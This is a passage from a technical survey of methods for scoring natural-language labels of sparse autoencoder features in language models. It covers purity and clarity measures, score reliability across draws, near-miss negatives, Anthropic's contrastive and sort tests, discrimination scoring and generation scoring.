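- **Faithfulness** changes the feature's activation while the model is writing and measures how much more often the output expresses the label.

Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect on the model, so it doesn't test whether the label describes the right inputs.

Clarity and responsiveness both use this formula, where A is the chance that the feature is more active on a text that fits the label than on one that does not:

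score = |2A − 1|

If we treat activity as yes or no and count ties as half, clarity equals the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature minus the share of other texts that do. For a rare feature, the second share is close to zero, so clarity is close to the label's precision on the generated texts.

Purity turns the usual comparison around. It treats the label as the truth and the feature's activation as the prediction, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall. Puri and colleagues rank the rated texts from the strongest activation to the weakest and calculate the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. With yes-or-no activity and a label that fits every active text, the result is:

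purity = P + (1 − P) × s

Here P is the label's precision in the sample, defined as before, and s is the share of the sample that the label fits. The label "text about science" would have a purity of only 0.07 in ordinary text, but 0.98 in an even mix of active texts and random negatives. Purity therefore penalises broad labels only if the sample contains enough texts that fit the label without activating the feature.

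Oikarinen and colleagues tested the same formula under the name inverse AUPRC. It passed both tests on real units but failed the Extra Labels Test for simulated units that were active on half of all inputs.

Puri and colleagues describe two broad labels that show how much the sample matters. One feature is labelled "belt" but is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under your belt. Clarity was low because texts written about belts rarely activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because the natural texts included few other belts. The second label was so broad that responsiveness and purity were both low. Averaging the measures into one score would have hidden this difference.

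The separate measures also show which qualities of labels get worse as SAEs grow. Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels for an SAE with 16,000 features and one with 65,000. Average clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. They suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so the exact concept is harder for the explainer to identify. This fits the concern that labels become too broad as features become narrower, although a label can also have low clarity because it is wrong.

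They also tested published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity, so choosing labels by simulation score didn't select for purity. The lower purity doesn't prove that the labels were too broad, because purity can also be low when a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

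FADE discards texts that the scorer rates as "partially expressed". This simplifies the calculation, but it also removes many of the borderline texts on which a vague label causes disagreement. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched GPT-4o's on only 45 percent of these texts.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free English, uses adapted versions of all four measures.

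### A harmonic mean without the firing rate

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a formula that resembles F1 but replaces precision with specificity. They compare SAEs trained on single tokens with SAEs trained on the average activation over a longer stretch of text. For each of 1,000 features per SAE, a language model reads the label and eight passages of 128 tokens, four active and four inactive. If r₊ is the share of active passages it accepts and r₋ is the share of inactive passages it rejects, the score is their harmonic mean:

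score = 2 × r₊ × r₋ / (r₊ + r₋)

This is stricter than balanced accuracy when one of the two shares is very low. A label that fits every passage or none gets 0 instead of 0.5.

However, neither share depends on the firing rate, so the formula has the same weakness as balanced accuracy for rare features. If "text about science" fits every active passage and about 5 percent of inactive ones, its expected score is still about 0.97. If the four inactive passages are random, the label has an 82 percent chance of fitting none of them and getting a perfect score. Averaging over 1,000 features reduces the noise, but the average still doesn't measure precision, so two SAEs could have the same average score even if one had much broader labels.

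### Scores that depend on the draw

A formula that penalises breadth is useful only if it gives similar results when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash scored all the labels.

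They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, using general web text, a second web collection, Wikipedia and computer code
- the random draw of ten activating passages from a feature's strongest 100
- the explainer, using Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases
- the SAE design, using three types

The random draw accounted for 67 percent of the variance in purity for Pythia-160M (63 percent according to an appendix) and 62 percent for Apertus-8B. The SAE design accounted for about 1 percent or less. Someone comparing the purity of two SAEs on a single draw could easily mistake a difference between samples for a difference between SAEs.

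To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that each feature gets about the same score every time. They treat values below 0.5 as poor.

| Score | New draw | Paraphrased label |
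|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.86 and 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.82 and 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 and 0.16 | 0.24 and 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 and −0.08 | 0.65 and 0.85 |

Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second. None of the four scores was reliable across draws. Rewording the label had much less effect than changing the passages, except in fuzzing.

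For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. This suggests that the simulation score varied because of the test passages, not the labels.

Part of the variation may come from the experiment's design. Average purity on Pythia ranged from 0.30 to 0.62 across the five draws, but with about 240 features, independent random draws should change the average by only about 0.01 or 0.02. Something must have affected many features in the same draw, so the 62 and 67 percent figures may not apply to a pipeline that samples separately for each feature.

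A shared shift in the average would leave the order of the features unchanged, so it can't explain all of the instability. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten or twenty features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as often as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the best-explained features from one draw may therefore get a largely different list from another.

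Detection was the most stable of the four overall, but a more stable test isn't necessarily a better test of breadth. A test that hardly responds to false positives can give steady scores to a label that is far too broad, whereas any test that responds strongly to them will vary if the sample contains only a few.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test with several draws and reporting how well the scores and the top features agree across them. To estimate precision, a tester could also pool the negatives from all the draws. Thirty draws of 100 different random negatives would provide the 3,000 needed to support a precision of 0.5 for a feature active on one text in 1,000, if the label fitted none of those negatives.

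## Tests with near-miss examples from the corpus

Most random negatives have nothing to do with the label being tested. For the feature that is active only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", a passage about volcanoes can't show that the label "stop" is too broad, but a passage about a bus stop can. If one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", a tester needs about 3,000 random negatives for a 95 percent chance of drawing one that does. Near-miss negatives resemble the activating examples, so the tester needs far fewer. Even if the label fits only half of them, five give a 97 percent chance of showing that it is too broad.

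Random negatives are still common. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues scored detection with ten random negatives per feature.

### How the mix of negatives changes the score

Suppose a label fits every activating example. A share h of the negatives are near misses that the label also fits. The rest are random passages, and the label fits a share f of those. The label then rules out (1 − h)(1 − f) of the negatives, so:

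balanced accuracy = ½[1 + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to two broad labels and, for comparison, a narrow label that misses a tenth of the activating examples but fits none of the negatives.

| Share of near misses (h) | "Text about science" (f = 0.05) | "Stop" (f = 0.001) | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.95 |
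| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

With random negatives alone, both broad labels score higher than the narrow one. Six near misses among 100 negatives are enough to put the narrow label ahead of "text about science". The science label's score falls to 0.74 when half the negatives are near misses, and to chance when all of them are.

The table also shows that the method can detect when a label is too broad but gives little indication of how much too broad it is. "Text about science" fits fifty times as much text as "stop", yet their scores at h = 0.5 differ by only 0.012. Once near misses make up a large part of the test, the score depends mainly on how many of them the tester included.

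Some tests already mix different kinds of incorrect examples. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on a more compact SAE design, half of the incorrect fuzzing items are activating passages with the wrong tokens marked, and the other half are inactive passages with random marks. The paper shows one feature that is active on the words "said in an". Its label begins "Structural elements in discourse" and later includes prepositional phrases, which occur in most English sentences. The label scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. The fuzzing score could be lower because some of the wrong marks fell on words that fit the label, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

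### Finding near misses

One approach uses the SAE itself. Because of feature splitting, a large SAE often has several features with related meanings, and these tend to have similar directions. The passages that activate a feature's neighbours are therefore likely to resemble its own. A test based on neighbours works as follows:

1. Measure how closely the feature's direction d₁ matches the direction d₂ of every other feature, using the cosine similarity (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|). A value of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles.
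2. Keep the features with the highest similarity.
3. Collect passages that activate these neighbours.
4. Discard any passage on which the original feature is also active.
5. Mix the remaining passages with the feature's activating examples and run detection as usual.

Another approach compares the passages directly. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for EleutherAI's Delphi software, describes an option that embeds activating and inactive passages with a small model, then builds a search index to retrieve the inactive passages closest to the activating ones. This method doesn't need any other features, so it also works for single neurons.

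A tester can also look for the same token in a different context. For the "stop" feature, the tester searches the corpus for "stop" and keeps the passages where the feature is inactive. In a fuzzing test, the tester can mark "stop" in both the active and inactive passages, so the scorer can't tell them apart by the number of marks.

Some features are active on a word wherever it appears, so they have no same-token negatives. EleutherAI looked for such features in GPT-2 by selecting those whose strongest activations fell on at most twenty different tokens. For each token, the team built two nonsense sentences from that token and 19 random ones, then checked whether the feature was still active. A substantial share of features in the early layers stayed active. A label that just names the word is exactly right for such a feature, and finding no same-token negatives is evidence that a feature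 is of this kind.

Each approach can miss mistakes that another would catch. For the feature that responds to captions mentioning a scale bar, labelled "text about science", a search for the token "bar" would return passages about pubs and chocolate, which the label correctly rules out. An embedding search would do better, because the passages closest to the captions are probably other scientific captions. For the "stop" feature, a token search would do better, because an embedding search might return passages about determination that never use the word "stop". Neighbouring features help only where the SAE has a feature for the text that the label wrongly covers. If no feature close to the "stop" feature responds to bus stops, the test won't include them.

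### What happened when researchers used them

In 2024, EleutherAI took the top ten activating examples from the ten features with directions most similar to the target feature's and used them as negatives in detection. Balanced accuracy fell from more than 80 percent to about chance, then rose again as the team moved to more distant neighbours.

The scorer performed at chance, accepting the neighbours' passages about as often as the feature's own. EleutherAI concluded that the labels were not precise enough to separate very similar contexts, but added that the scorer was not the only cause of the result. The test skipped step 4, so some of the supposed negatives may have activated the feature.

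The passages taken from neighbouring features were also those features' strongest examples. EleutherAI's ordinary detection test drew activating examples from the full range of activation strengths. If the neighbour test did the same, it sometimes set a weak example of the feature against a strong example of its neighbour. If the label loosely described both features, the neighbour's passage could easily look like the better match.

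Broad and vague labels can both score near chance. A tester can tell them apart by reporting recall and specificity separately, because the scorer accepts nearly every example for a broad label but may accept only about half of each set for a vague one.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to prove labels wrong by searching for negatives similar to the activating sentences. They report that this exposes biases in existing labelling methods. They also propose a label format with separate components and an explainer that revises its labels over several rounds, exploring alternatives in a tree. Both improved the labels. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use counterexamples written by a language model.

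The most detailed figures come from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, and drew 100 random features from each. One model wrote each label from up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. A different model then scored the label on up to 50 activating examples and 50 random negatives. A harder version used negative passages on which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active.

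Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B alternated as explainer and scorer. The table shows the average AUROC across the eight models. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Explainer | Scorer | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.76 | 0.68 |

AUROC fell in all 16 combinations of model and explainer, by between 0.04 and 0.16. On average, the labels lost 30 to 40 percent of their margin over guessing. For a separate group of features, the 100 in each model whose removal most damaged its predictions, AUROC fell in all but one combination. With Mistral as explainer, the score for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 0.586 to 0.625.

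An AUROC of 0.68 is well above chance, whereas the scores for EleutherAI's labels fell almost to chance. Delisle and Tan excluded passages that activated the feature, which may explain part of the difference. Their SAEs were also much smaller, with between about 3,000 and 16,000 features, compared with about 131,000 in the GPT-2 SAE from EleutherAI's main experiments. With fewer features, the nearest neighbour is likely to be less similar. A high AUROC is also easier to reach than a high balanced accuracy, because it requires only that the scorer rank the passages correctly, not that it use the right threshold between yes and no.

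### Anthropic's contrastive and sort evaluations

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests that use close comparisons but no written label. The scorer receives examples that activate a feature, with the strongest tokens and their activations, and has to infer what the examples have in common.

The contrastive evaluation came from a problem that Anthropic's researchers had met in practice. A feature that seemed to be about flowers might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the feature didn't match a clear concept or the researchers' reading of it was too loose. To measure how often this happens, they started from a list of about a hundred concepts, including photosynthesis, sarcasm and unbalanced brackets in code. The test then has four steps:

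1. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept.
2. The researchers find features that are active on one sentence and inactive on the other.
3. The scorer reads a feature's activating examples and predicts which of the two sentences activates it.
4. The score is the share of correct predictions, either as a plain average or with more weight on strong activations.

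Suppose the two sentences are about eating an apple and eating a pear, and a feature is active only on the first. A scorer that treats the feature as being about fruit can't distinguish the sentences and will be right half the time. To do better, it has to identify from the examples that the feature is specifically about apples. The sentences are artificial, unlike passages from a corpus, but the language model writes them without seeing any feature or label.

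In the sort evaluation, the scorer sees the strongest examples of two features and another passage, and decides which feature the passage is more likely to activate. Anthropic designed it partly because SAEs contain clusters of related features that seem to represent the same concept but are active in different contexts. It tests this distinction better when the researchers pair features from the same cluster, because two random features will usually have little in common.

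Anthropic used both evaluations to compare six SAE designs, with Claude 3 Haiku as the scorer and about 260,000 features in the standard SAE. To decide which versions of the tests to trust, the researchers checked which scores improved steadily as they added features or training data. They selected the sort evaluation with random pairs, among others. The newer designs did better than the standard one, but the tests probably weren't precise enough to distinguish the newer designs from each other.

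Anthropic used the sort evaluation again in its 2025 work on circuit tracing, which follows how features inside a model affect one another. A reader who commented on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about this work, put the error at around 10 percent and found that slightly concerning. The reader compared it with the error of a scorer that knows only which of k equally large groups each feature belongs to. Two random features fall in the same group with probability 1/k, and the scorer then has to guess, so:

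error = 1 / (2k)

The error is 2 percent with 25 groups and 10 percent with five. So if the pairs were random, a scorer could have been right 90 percent of the time by sorting features into five broad subjects, such as science, law, sport, code and everything else. A scorer can do well on random pairs with only a very loose understanding of each feature.

Neither of Anthropic's evaluations uses a label, so they can't show whether a particular label is too broad. To test a label with either method, a researcher would have to give the scorer that label in place of the examples. Paulo and Belrose also test features without written labels.

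### Discrimination scoring

McCann proposes a label test of this kind in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Human annotators gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features. A detection score doesn't measure whether a label like this identifies one of those features or describes them all.

For a feature f, discrimination scoring first finds the k features that are most often active on the same texts. It measures this by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbour g, it then draws pairs of texts:

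t⁺: a text on which f is active and g is not

t⁻: a text on which g is active and f is not

The scorer uses f's label to estimate the probability that each text activates f. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability. If "plural nouns" describes f and g equally well, the scorer does no better than chance, so the label gets about 0.5 even if it scores well on ordinary detection.

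McCann estimates that testing eight neighbours with four pairs each would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The paper proposes the test but doesn't run it, so there are no results to compare with the drops that EleutherAI and Delisle and Tan measured.

The test's two requirements also conflict. The neighbours are the features that most often share texts with f, but the pairs need texts on which only one of the two features is active. If g is active on every text that activates f, no t⁺ exists. If a researcher counts activity token by token, a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" never overlaps with one for words starting with a capital "L", so the test would leave out the comparison that shows the label "starts with L" is too broad.

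*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* also suggests a correction that takes no extra model calls, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. The score for "plural nouns", a label shared by 101 features, would be divided by 101. The correction only counts labels with identical wording, so an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural". It also doesn't penalize a label that only one feature has, even though that label may be far too broad.

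### Negatives that activate the feature

Similar features are often active on the same passages. If a tester uses a neighbour's passages without checking them, the scorer may correctly accept some and lose points for it. Let m be the share of supposed negatives on which the feature is in fact active. If the scorer accepts these as often as it accepts other activating passages, then:

measured score − 0.5 = (1 − m) × (correct score − 0.5)

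Here the correct score is the balanced accuracy the label would get on genuine near misses. A label with a correct score of 0.80 would still get 0.65 if the feature were active on half of the supposed negatives. The score would fall to chance only if the feature were active on almost all of them. Shared passages could therefore explain some of the fall in EleutherAI's test, but probably not all of it.

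The tester can easily fix this by discarding every passage on which the feature is active, since the activations are already available. Delisle and Tan did this, and it is part of how pairs are chosen in discrimination scoring. Scores still fell in Delisle and Tan's test, so passages that activate both features aren't the only cause of the problem.

Weak activations make the check less clear. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a small test of a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The sentences ranged from unrelated to clearly about coffee, and both the highest and the average activation rose at each step. A passage loosely related to coffee may therefore activate the feature a little. If a tester counts only activations above some threshold, they will treat such a passage as a near-miss negative even though the feature responds to it.

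Feature absorption causes a problem that discarding passages doesn't solve. In the earlier example, an algebra feature absorbs the direction for mathematics, and the mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra. If the two original directions are equally long and at right angles, the algebra feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mathematics direction. Delisle and Tan count features from two training runs as the same if their similarity reaches 0.7. A neighbour search would therefore return passages about algebra among its first results. The label "mathematics" would fit all of them, but the feature would be inactive on them, so the label would lose points for a gap in the feature.

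### What the score can estimate

Near misses are not representative of ordinary text, so the share of them that a label fits doesn't estimate its false-positive rate there. A label that fits half of the near misses may fit almost nothing else. For the same reason, precision calculated from the test means little. This may not matter when choosing between two labels for the same feature, because both are tested on the same passages. The better label is the one that rules out more near misses without losing recall.

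A tester can correct for the sampling and estimate precision if the near misses come from a pool of known size. Suppose the pool is the tenth of the corpus that most resembles the activating examples. The tester draws 100 inactive passages at random from this pool, and the label fits 45 of them. The label's false-positive rate in the whole corpus is then at least about 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.045. For a feature that is active on one passage in 1,000, precision can be no higher than about 0.02. The tester doesn't need to sample the other nine-tenths of the corpus to establish this limit.

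Showing that a label has high precision is still difficult. Even if the label fits none of the 100 near misses, it could fit some text outside the pool, and the tester would need thousands of random negatives to rule that out. Rejecting a bad label with near misses therefore takes far fewer examples than confirming a good one.

### Comparing scores from different tests

A label's score on near-miss negatives depends on how near they are, which is a particular problem when comparing SAEs of different sizes. Features in a larger SAE usually have closer neighbours, and EleutherAI found that labels score worse against closer neighbours. A larger SAE's labels could therefore score lower than a smaller SAE's even if they were just as precise.

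Delisle and Tan's figures show that the choice of negatives can remove a gap between two models' scores. With Qwen as the explainer and random negatives, labels for randomly chosen features scored 0.833 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.753 for GPT-2. With harder negatives, the scores were 0.675 and 0.677.

The same thing happened in some comparisons between training methods. Delisle and Tan propose training an SAE only after removing the direction along which a model's activations vary most. They tested the effect on each model's 100 most important features. With Mistral as explainer and random negatives, their method raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.715 for GPT-2 and from 0.586 to 0.699 for Qwen-2.5-7B. With harder negatives, the gains disappeared, and the AUROC fell from 0.629 to 0.619 for GPT-2 and from 0.625 to 0.621 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These drops are too small to count against the method. With random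 negatives, the method had improved scores on six models with both explainers. Nine of those twelve improvements remained with harder negatives, eight of them smaller than before.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing negatives independently of the SAE, such as with an embedding search over one fixed corpus, and by reporting the scores for random and near-miss negatives side by side. However, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* acknowledges that neighbours chosen by shared activity, by embedding or by direction would give different discrimination scores. McCann expects the ranking of labels to be reasonably stable across these choices, but nobody has checked this for discrimination scoring.

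### Showing near misses to the explainer

An explainer given only activating examples has no evidence of where the feature stops being active. Near misses can supply that evidence before scoring. When a user turns on Delphi's embedding search, the software switches to an explainer that also receives inactive passages. In the sample settings in *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer receives up to 15 activating examples and five near misses, so that it is less likely to name something both sets share.

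*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) does the same for neurons in image models. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, it finds a similar image that activates the neuron only weakly. A model that can read images then receives a grid of the strongly activating images and a grid of the weakly activating ones, and describes what appears only in the first. The strongly activating images often share an object or a texture, and without the second grid the model tends to describe that instead of what the neuron responds to.

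Five near misses can rule out only a few mistakes. For the scale-bar feature, five scientific passages without captions would be enough to reject "text about science", but the explainer might then propose "captions of scientific figures", which is still too broad. The tester would need other near misses, such as captions without a scale bar, to reject that label. The near misses used for scoring should also differ from the ones the explainer saw, since an explainer can write a label that excludes those five passages and still covers thousands like them.

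## Tests with text written to fit or break the label

A corpus may not contain near misses for a label, and the tester has to find any that it does contain. A language model can instead write test passages on request. In generation scoring, the tester gives a writer model the label but none of the feature's examples, and the writer model produces several passages that fit the label. The tester then runs the original model on these passages and counts how many activate the feature.

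### What the score measures

If the writer follows the label, every passage fits it, so the share of passages that activate the feature (the generation score) is the label's precision over those passages. The score requires no negative examples and doesn't depend on the feature's firing rate. Huang and colleagues' precision test for neurons worked in much the same way, and so does the clarity measure in FADE.

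In ordinary text, the label "text about science" had a precision of 0.02 for its rare feature. If the writer's passages resembled the scientific passages in the corpus, a test with ten of them would have an 82 percent chance of containing no active passages. Ten active passages out of ten would be good evidence for a label, because that result would occur less than 5 percent of the time if precision over the writer's passages were below 0.74. To show a precision of 0.74 in ordinary text, a tester would need about 8,500 random negatives with no false positives.

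The tester also has to decide what counts as active. If a feature is active on a tenth of all tokens, a 20-token passage on any subject has about an 88 percent chance of activating it at least once, so almost any label would score well. The tester can avoid this problem by requiring a strong activation or, as FADE does, by comparing the written passages with ordinary text.

EleutherAI tried generation scoring in 2024 on 300 labels from a GPT-2 SAE with about 131,000 features, using ten passages written to fit each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages didn't activate the feature. The team suggested that the writer may have been too weak or that the labels may have left out context required for activation. Low feature sensitivity could also be responsible, since a feature can fail to activate on text that fits even a perfect label.

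Later results suggest that generation scoring separates labels that other tests rate almost equally. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 proposes four labels from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, writes a test passage for each label, and checks how strongly that passage activates the feature. It then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another passage. The study compared the resulting labels with ones GPT-5 wrote in a single step using Neuronpedia's method. It used ten features from each of twelve layers, four in each of three models. The table shows averages over the twelve layers.

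| Test | Single-step labels | *SAGE* labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations on held-out text | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Writing text that activates the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Some of the larger gap is expected, because *SAGE* revises its labels after trying them on written text. But the single-step labels also did far worse on the second test than on the first, as one would expect if many were too broad.

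### Training an explainer on the activations

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activation on written text to train the explainer itself. Their explainer is a language model that reads no example passages. Instead, the researchers add the feature's direction to the explainer's own activations and ask it for a label. Training has five steps:

1. The explainer learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels for between 10,000 and 40,000 features of one layer.
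2. It writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features.
3. A writer model produces four short passages for each candidate. The candidate's reward is the strongest activation in any of the four.
4. The researchers pair the candidate that has the highest reward with the best of those that scored at least 15 percent lower.
5. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write the first label of each pair and less likely to write the second.

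The explainer then repeats steps 2 to 5. The rejected labels are often plausible descriptions that don't activate the feature, so the explainer learns to avoid labels that only sound right.

The main evaluation used a different prompt to generate ten sentences per label. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half the highest strength Neuronpedia had recorded. The table gives the percentage of successes for 300 new features per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's default labels.

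| Model and layer | Default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

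The trained explainer did best on every layer, though its lead over Claude on Llama was only about three points. Its labels still failed on 42 to 73 percent of the sentences. A sentence that activated the feature at 40 percent of the maximum also counted as a failure, so not all of these failures are false positives in the usual sense.

In one example, the training narrowed the label of a Llama-3.1-8B feature. After the imitation step, the explainer described the feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten sentences succeeded. After the first round of activation feedback, the label was about shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and eight succeeded. The final label was about the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all ten succeeded.

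He and colleagues also describe a feature of Gemma-2-9B that Neuronpedia labels "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about an HTML button, written from this label, produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart and several of its components, including a core library and a class called Zone. A sentence written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

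The web development label is clearly too broad, but the Dart label may be too narrow. The Dart test sentence contains nearly every term the label lists, so the result doesn't show which terms are necessary to activate the feature. Ordinary Dart code may contain only one or two of them. The test also doesn't show whether the label covers the other text that activates the feature.

Broad labels also tend to be alike. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and a very different one as technical terms related to databases and software development. In one Llama layer, 15.9 percent of the feature pairs with the least similar directions (the bottom tenth) had default labels that ranked in the top tenth of all pairs for similarity. The share would be about 10 percent if labels were unrelated to directions. SAEExplainer reduced the actual share to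 3.7 percent.

The reward in step 3 is less strict than the main evaluation, because it uses only the best of four passages. If a label's precision over the writer's passages is P, the chance that at least one of them activates the feature is:

1 − (1 − P)⁴

At a precision of 0.02, that chance is 8 percent, so a label as broad as "text about science" would usually lose. At a precision of 0.5, it is 94 percent, so a moderately broad label is at little disadvantage to an exact one under this reward.

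He and colleagues report another test that is lenient for a similar reason. The writer produces five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. If the unrelated sentences all score zero, the label passes when just one of the first five activates the feature, so a label with a precision of 0.3 would pass 83 percent of the time. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 63 percent of the default labels passed this test, although only 21 percent of sentences succeeded in the main evaluation.

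### Text written to break the label "reasoning"

Several research groups have identified SAE features that they call reasoning features, because the features are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested that label. (An earlier version of the study had the title *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.)

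They first selected features in the usual way, by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on general web text. The measure was Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on web text) / pooled standard deviation

The features kept for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset were the 100 with the highest d. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference. But random web text, like random negatives, makes the comparison easy. Worked solutions contain words such as "wait" and "let" far more often than other writing, so a feature that responds only to those words could be selected.

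Ma and colleagues inserted cue words into web text that contained no reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly, then added two or three of them at the start of the text, scattered them through it, or substituted them for other words. In the main results, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features by a statistically significant amount.

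The upper figure includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the most effective way of inserting the words for each feature. Large effects (d of at least 0.8) occurred in 23 to 66 percent of features. "Reasoning" is a poor label for these features, because a few inserted words activate them strongly in text that contains no reasoning.

The remaining features needed more than a few cue words. Ma and colleagues gave 248 of them to Gemini 3 Pro, along with each feature's strongest tokens and some passages that activated it. Gemini guessed what the feature responded to, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

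- **Text without reasoning that activates the feature.** The activation had to exceed half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- **Reasoning that doesn't activate the feature.** Gemini paraphrased passages that had activated it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. The activation had to fall below 5 percent of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had at least three successes of each kind. The study classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature and 236, with high confidence, as something else. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

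Ma and colleagues call the first kind of counterexample a false positive, because they treat the feature as a detector of reasoning. The prediction table uses the label to predict when the feature is active, so there the same counterexample is a false negative, and a paraphrase that leaves the feature inactive is a false positive. The label "reasoning" fails in both directions. It covers worked solutions that lack the phrases that activate the feature, and it misses other text that contains them, such as a guide to a city's bus routes that opens with "Let's break down the options". A narrower label, such as "mathematical reasoning", would still miss such text, so the label has to name the phrases.

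The study explains why SAEs might learn phrases in place of reasoning. A cue such as "wait" is similar in every solution, so an SAE can represent it with one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies between solutions and is spread over many directions, each with a small value. The penalty on activity pushes those small values to zero but leaves the larger value for the cue. The proof uses a simplified model in which the SAE already has all the right directions, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that it explains every feature in the experiments.

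Counterexamples show that a label can fail, but not how often it does. If a label is correct for 90 percent of a writer's passages, the writer still has a 59 percent chance of finding at least three errors in 30 attempts. Gemini also received the results of earlier rounds, so it could look for weak points. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning would show how often a good label survives. The study also tests only single features chosen by comparing activations, and it acknowledges that reasoning may be spread over many features.

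### Typical passages can hide a broad label

Generation scoring depends on which passages the writer thinks of first. Suppose the texts that fit a label fall into several kinds. If w is each kind's share of the writer's passages and p is the share of that kind that activates the feature, then:

generation score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Precision in ordinary text uses the same values of p, but each w is that kind's share of the corpus text that fits the label.

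When test passages are written to fit a label, the label's precision depends on which uses of the word the writer chooses. If a feature labeled "stop" is active only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", and these phrases make up a tenth of all uses of the word, the label's precision in ordinary text is 0.1. In written passages, it would be 0.7 if the writer used one of the two phrases in seven passages out of ten, and 0 if the writer thought only of buses and traffic and used neither. EleutherAI raised a related concern about a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The writer might use only "don't", so the test would not check whether the feature is active after "won't".

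Prompts can make this worse. In the lenient test with five sentences of each kind, the writer is told that it doesn't have to "include all groups" in the label and should choose examples it is confident about. In the main evaluation, the writer is asked for varied contexts, but also for sentences that would activate the feature strongly. To find the errors in a broad label, a tester needs unusual passages that still fit it. More passages would help only if they were more varied. Puri and colleagues note that such test sets typically contain only 5 to 20 texts, often with rigid sentence structures.

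### Why narrow labels have an advantage

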